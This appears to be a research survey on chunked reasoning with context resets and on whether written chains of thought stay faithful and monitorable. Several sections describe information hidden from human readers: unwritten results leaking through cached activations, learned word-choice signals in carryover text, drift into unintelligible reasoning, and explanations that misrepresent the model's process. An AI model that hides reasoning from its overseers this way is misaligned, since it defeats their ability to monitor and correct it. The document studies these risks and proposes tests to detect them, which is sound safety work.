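After a context reset, the deleted reasoning can affect the next chunk only through the carryover. The software enforces this, so it holds for untrained models too. In symbols:

P(next chunk | question, carryover, deleted reasoning) = P(next chunk | question, carryover)

If two attempts at a problem took completely different routes but ended with the same carryover, the model would give every possible continuation the same probability in both. This holds only if "carryover" includes everything the software copies, which for Delethink means the 100 opening tokens as well as the tail.

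The equation holds because the model recomputes the carryover's keys and values after the reset. The software can keep the question's keys and values because the model computed them before it wrote any reasoning.

### A six-token comparison

Aghajohari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four attention patterns on a six-token text. Tokens A and B are the question, C to F are the reasoning so far, and the model is about to write G. The sliding window covers the previous two tokens.

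| Method | Earlier tokens that G can attend to | What was visible when the model computed the keys and values of E and F | Can unwritten results from C and D reach G? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | A, B, C, D, E, F | All earlier tokens | Yes |
| Sliding window | E, F | C and D for E, D and E for F | Yes, through E and F |
| Sliding window with the question kept | A, B, E, F | The same, plus A and B | Yes, through E and F |
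| Delethink | A, B, E, F | Only A, B and E, after the reset | No |

In the last two rows, G can attend to the same four tokens. But if the model works out part of a product while processing D and never writes it down, a sliding window may keep that partial result in the stored values of E and F, where G can use it. Delethink recomputes E and F without C and D, so the partial result is lost.

In a deep model, this leakage can reach far beyond the window, because each layer can carry information forward by another window length. With a 4,000-token window and 30 layers, a token could in principle receive information from text 120,000 tokens earlier.

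If developers use a sliding window inside each chunk but still reset the context between chunks, the guarantee holds at each reset. Aghajohari and colleagues sketch an untested alternative that carries over a fixed number of KV cache entries instead of text. That would limit computation in the same way, but a reader could no longer see what the model had carried over.

### What cached activations carry

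*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng et al., 2026) tested how much a model uses this unwritten information. Its models divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. The software then deletes the block but keeps the memento's keys and values, which the model computed while it could still see the block. The context is therefore not reset, although the method resembles a summary carryover.

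The researchers compared this with a version that discards the stored keys and values after each memento and recomputes them from the question and the mementos alone, without changing the mementos' text. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of their Qwen3-8B model fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. They sampled only 8 answers per problem for the second score, compared with 64 for the first, but the 15-point drop is still more than four times its standard error.

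This shows that the model relied on information that was not in its mementos. It doesn't show that resets lower scores by 15 points in general, because this model was trained with the stored activations available, which reduced the pressure to write everything down. A model trained with resets has to work without those activations, and Delethink matched LongCoT at the same budget. A fairer test would train one model with resets and another without, on the same data.

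Kontonis and colleagues also inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of real reasoning traces. The mementos did not mention the passcode. They trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the digits from the mementos' keys and values. Guessing would get 10% of the digits right.

The probe did no better than chance on the first memento, which came before the passcode. It recovered 65% of the digits for Qwen3-8B and 71% for Qwen3-32B from the second memento, which the model wrote while the passcode was still in context. It still recovered 27% and 23% from the third, which the model wrote after the software had deleted the passcode. With a context reset, the probe would also do no better than chance on the third memento, because the model would have computed that memento's keys and values from text unrelated to the passcode.

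The drop in accuracy suggests that the model uses some of the leaked information, which a successful probe alone would not prove. The leak seems to come from the architecture rather than from training. In a small transformer trained on synthetic data, the leak stayed equally strong throughout training, and traces of the deleted information were still detectable seven blocks later.

### What a reset does not guarantee

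The guarantee applies only at chunk boundaries. Within a chunk, a step can still depend on a result the model computed 3,000 tokens earlier and never wrote down. The model always produces the final answer inside a chunk, and an attempt that ends in its first chunk never goes through a reset. In Delethink's main training run, the average trace was only about one chunk long.

Shorter chunks would leave less room for unwritten steps, but very short ones reduce accuracy. Training may also favor longer chunks. When Kontonis and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning with accuracy as the only reward, it began to write fewer, longer chunks, and they had to cap each one at 7,000 tokens. InftyThink+'s efficiency reward also favors fewer, longer chunks.

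The model may also make little use of the carryover in the next chunk, because the question is still in the prompt and it can solve the problem again from the beginning. In that case, the equation would still hold, but the carried-over text would reveal little about how the model got its answer. In Reasoning Cache, very few chunks visibly started over, but a model can refer to a summary and still reach its answer without relying on it.

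Finally, the carryover may contain information that a human reader misses. Suppose a model tends to write "thus" before results that are likely to be right and "so" before less reliable ones. In the next chunk, the model could use the difference to decide what to check, while a human would see two synonyms. This convention can develop without any intention to hide information, because reinforcement learning strengthens any habit that leads to more right answers. The same model writes and reads the text, so it can learn to produce the signal and to use it at the same time.

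The rewards do little to prevent this, because neither Delethink's reward nor the one Yan and colleagues use for InftyThink+ depends on whether a person can follow the text. Delethink also trains without a penalty for drifting from the original model, and such a penalty might have kept the wording closer to ordinary language. The papers on Delethink, InftyThink+ and Reasoning Cache don't report any search for hidden information of this kind, so there is no direct evidence for or against it.

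### Four ways to test the carryover

Researchers could investigate these possibilities by changing the carryover and letting the model continue.

| Change | Result that suggests the model uses the plain meaning | Result that suggests something else |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the text but keep every fact | Accuracy stays about the same | Accuracy falls, so the exact wording matters |
| Change one stated result | The model uses the new value, or openly corrects it | The model gets the original answer with no visible correction |
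| Delete the carryover | Accuracy falls to that of a fresh start with the same remaining budget | Accuracy doesn't fall, so the model didn't need the text |
| Give it to a different model | The other model gains about as much from it | The other model gains little, though it is equally capable |

None of these tests is enough alone. A drop in accuracy after deletion shows that the model depends on something in the carryover, but that could be either the plain meaning of the text or a hidden pattern in it. A drop after paraphrasing could mean that the original wording held hidden information, or just that the model works better with text in its own style.

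Changing a result in the summary is the most informative test when the researcher can predict the wrong answer it should cause. In the earlier example, 37 × 48 + 56 × 29 − 1,000, suppose the summary gives the first product as 1,767 instead of 1,776. A model that relies on the summary should then answer 2,391 instead of 2,400. If it answers 2,400, it may have recalculated the product or not used the summary.

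*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity in ordinary reasoning models. After researchers corrupt part of the reasoning, a model sometimes gives the right final answer even though its written reasoning is still wrong. The model may have memorised answers from a public benchmark, so the researchers repeated the test on problems that GPT-5 had rewritten with new numbers and names. For chunked reasoning, it would also help to alter results that take thousands of tokens to recompute, because the model could hardly correct them without visible work.

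The published experiments on chunked reasoners only partly cover these tests:

- **Paraphrase:** The closest experiment is the replacement of InftyThink+'s summaries with another model's, which slightly lowered the trained model's accuracy. But the other model also chose which facts to include, so this was more than a change of wording.
- **Changed result:** The papers report no deliberate test. The open correction of a wrong coordinate in Reasoning Cache's geometry example fits a model that reads the summary for its meaning, but it is a single case.
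- **Deletion:** The papers report no run with an empty carryover. The nearest is Reasoning Cache's test of answer-only summaries, which lowered accuracy.
- **Another model:** The only outside reader of InftyThink+'s summaries was R1-Distill 1.5B, which is weaker at reasoning and may share InftyThink+'s habits of wording, since InftyThink+ started from it. An equally capable model from another family would make a better reader.

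### Making the written reasoning the only route to the answer

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, ran versions of several of these tests on a stricter method. Their model reads a question and writes a short chain of thought, then has to predict the answer from that chain of thought alone, with the question removed. It therefore can't solve the problem again from the question, as a model can in Delethink and InftyThink+.

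Training rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more likely:

reward = ln P(correct answer | new reasoning) − ln P₀(correct answer | original model's reasoning)

P is the probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 10% to 40%, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. Viteri and colleagues use a variant of GRPO that trains the model both to write useful reasoning and to predict the answer from it. They also penalise reasoning that the original model would have been unlikely to write, partly to discourage hidden codes.

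They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with a version that could still see the question when answering. GSM8K and SVAMP contain school-level word problems, ARC-Challenge has school science questions, MMLU covers many academic subjects, and the addition task involves adding fifteen numbers. To test how much each model relied on its written reasoning, they deleted or replaced parts of it. The last column shows how many more percentage points of accuracy the model that couldn't see the question lost than the one that could, averaged over five ways of damaging the reasoning.

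| Task | Before training | Trained, question removed | Trained, question visible | Extra loss when the text is damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.3 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% | 25.0 points |
| MMLU | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% | 4.4 points |
| SVAMP | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% | 11.2 points |
| Addition | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | −1.5 points |

Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13 on MMLU. Damaging the reasoning generally reduced performance more for the model without the question, which Viteri and colleagues interpret as stronger reliance on the text. They found the same pattern when the model had to continue Wikipedia articles from a 50-token chain of thought.

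Some of this difference is built into the comparison, because deleting all of the reasoning leaves one model with nothing, while the other still has the question. The results therefore confirm that the restriction works, but they don't show that the model uses the text's plain meaning.

Replacing digits is the edit closest to changing a stated result. It hurt the two models about equally, with their losses differing by an average of only 0.5 points. That difference doesn't show how large each loss was, so the numbers may still have mattered. On the addition task, randomly replacing 20% of the characters made both models lose about half of their correct answers.

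The strongest evidence that the written reasoning has its ordinary meaning comes from tests with other models. As training went on, Llama's reasoning on GSM8K also raised the probability that Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2 assigned to the correct answers. Viteri and colleagues argue that GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, could not decipher a sophisticated hidden code.

That makes it unlikely that the useful information was entirely in a private code. But a chain of thought that states the final answer would help any reader, even if the earlier steps played no part in finding it. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer, not that it faithfully describes how the model found it. They did not test whether people could follow the text.

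Their results also don't transfer directly to Delethink. They use chains of thought of 50 to 150 tokens, compared with about 4,000 in Delethink's carryover, and keep the penalty for unusual wording that Delethink leaves out. A chunked method could borrow the main idea by removing the question after the first chunk. The model could no longer start over from the original question, but it would have to restate the problem in every carryover, which would use space and could introduce mistakes.

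### Does reinforcement learning make reasoning harder to read?

Reasoning is legible if a reader can follow it, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Studies of reinforcement learning often measure a related property, monitorability, which is how well a reader can use the model's output to detect specific facts about its behaviour. For example, researchers may add a hint to a question and check whether another model can tell from the reasoning that the hint influenced the answer.

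The most encouraging results come from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues. They found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the frontier models they studied, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Some of the tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known solution methods. When a model answers correctly, a monitor checks whether the reasoning shows one of those methods. Context resets reduce the compute needed for long reasoning, so they could help with monitoring if longer chunked reasoning is also easier to monitor.

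Guan and colleagues argue that monitoring usually doesn't require full faithfulness, as long as the text reveals the behaviour that matters. That standard is reasonable for detecting specific behaviours, but meeting it doesn't show that later reasoning depends only on what the text plainly says.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* provides evidence closer to the chunked methods, because one of its two models is R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting point for Delethink and the smaller InftyThink+ model. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) scored monitorability by multiplying the share of influenced answers that the monitor detected by the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly cleared. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, the score rose by as much as 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then fell by 0.04 over the next 500. These figures are averages over both models on science, coding and general-knowledge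 tests. The 0.11 rise is measured to the highest score in the first 300 steps, so noise probably exaggerates both the rise and the later decline.

Monitorability improved more when the training data was more varied, especially when it included tasks that require following precise instructions. Allowing longer responses during training appeared to limit the gains, even when it improved accuracy. Xiong and colleagues link the improvement mainly to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, not to answers depending more on the written reasoning. A higher monitorability score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the answer depends more on the text.

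Delethink and the smaller InftyThink+ model both trained for 1,000 steps on mathematics alone. Xiong and colleagues saw the gains stall in this kind of training, but they studied reasoning without resets, so the trend may not appear in chunked training.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that rewarding only the outcome may stop favouring legible reasoning as reinforcement learning is scaled up. Rewarding the reasoning text directly could teach the model to write acceptable explanations that no longer reflect how it reaches its decisions.

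Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models unfinished reasoning from stronger ones and measured how much it helped them complete the task. Across 84,000 traces from 12 reasoning models, traces from the most accurate models and from the most efficient ones helped least. The study compared different models, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, but it is a reason to check whether InftyThink+'s efficiency reward makes its reasoning harder for other models to use.

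In a LessWrong discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, one contributor quotes OpenAI's o3 model writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. The contributor attributes this to language drift, in which wording gradually changes because nothing rewards the model for writing like a person. They doubt that it is a more efficient code. One quotation is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a highly capable model can still write reasoning that people can't understand.

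Context resets could make a model's reasoning easier or harder for people to read. They penalise reasoning that depends on the KV cache, because the next chunk has to continue without it. This gives the model a good reason to write its results down, and ordinary language is an easy way to do so. But the same model reads the carryover, and it may understand shorthand that people don't. The incentive to use shorthand should be stronger when the carryover is small, as in Delethink's 2K contexts, than when there is room for 4,000 tokens.
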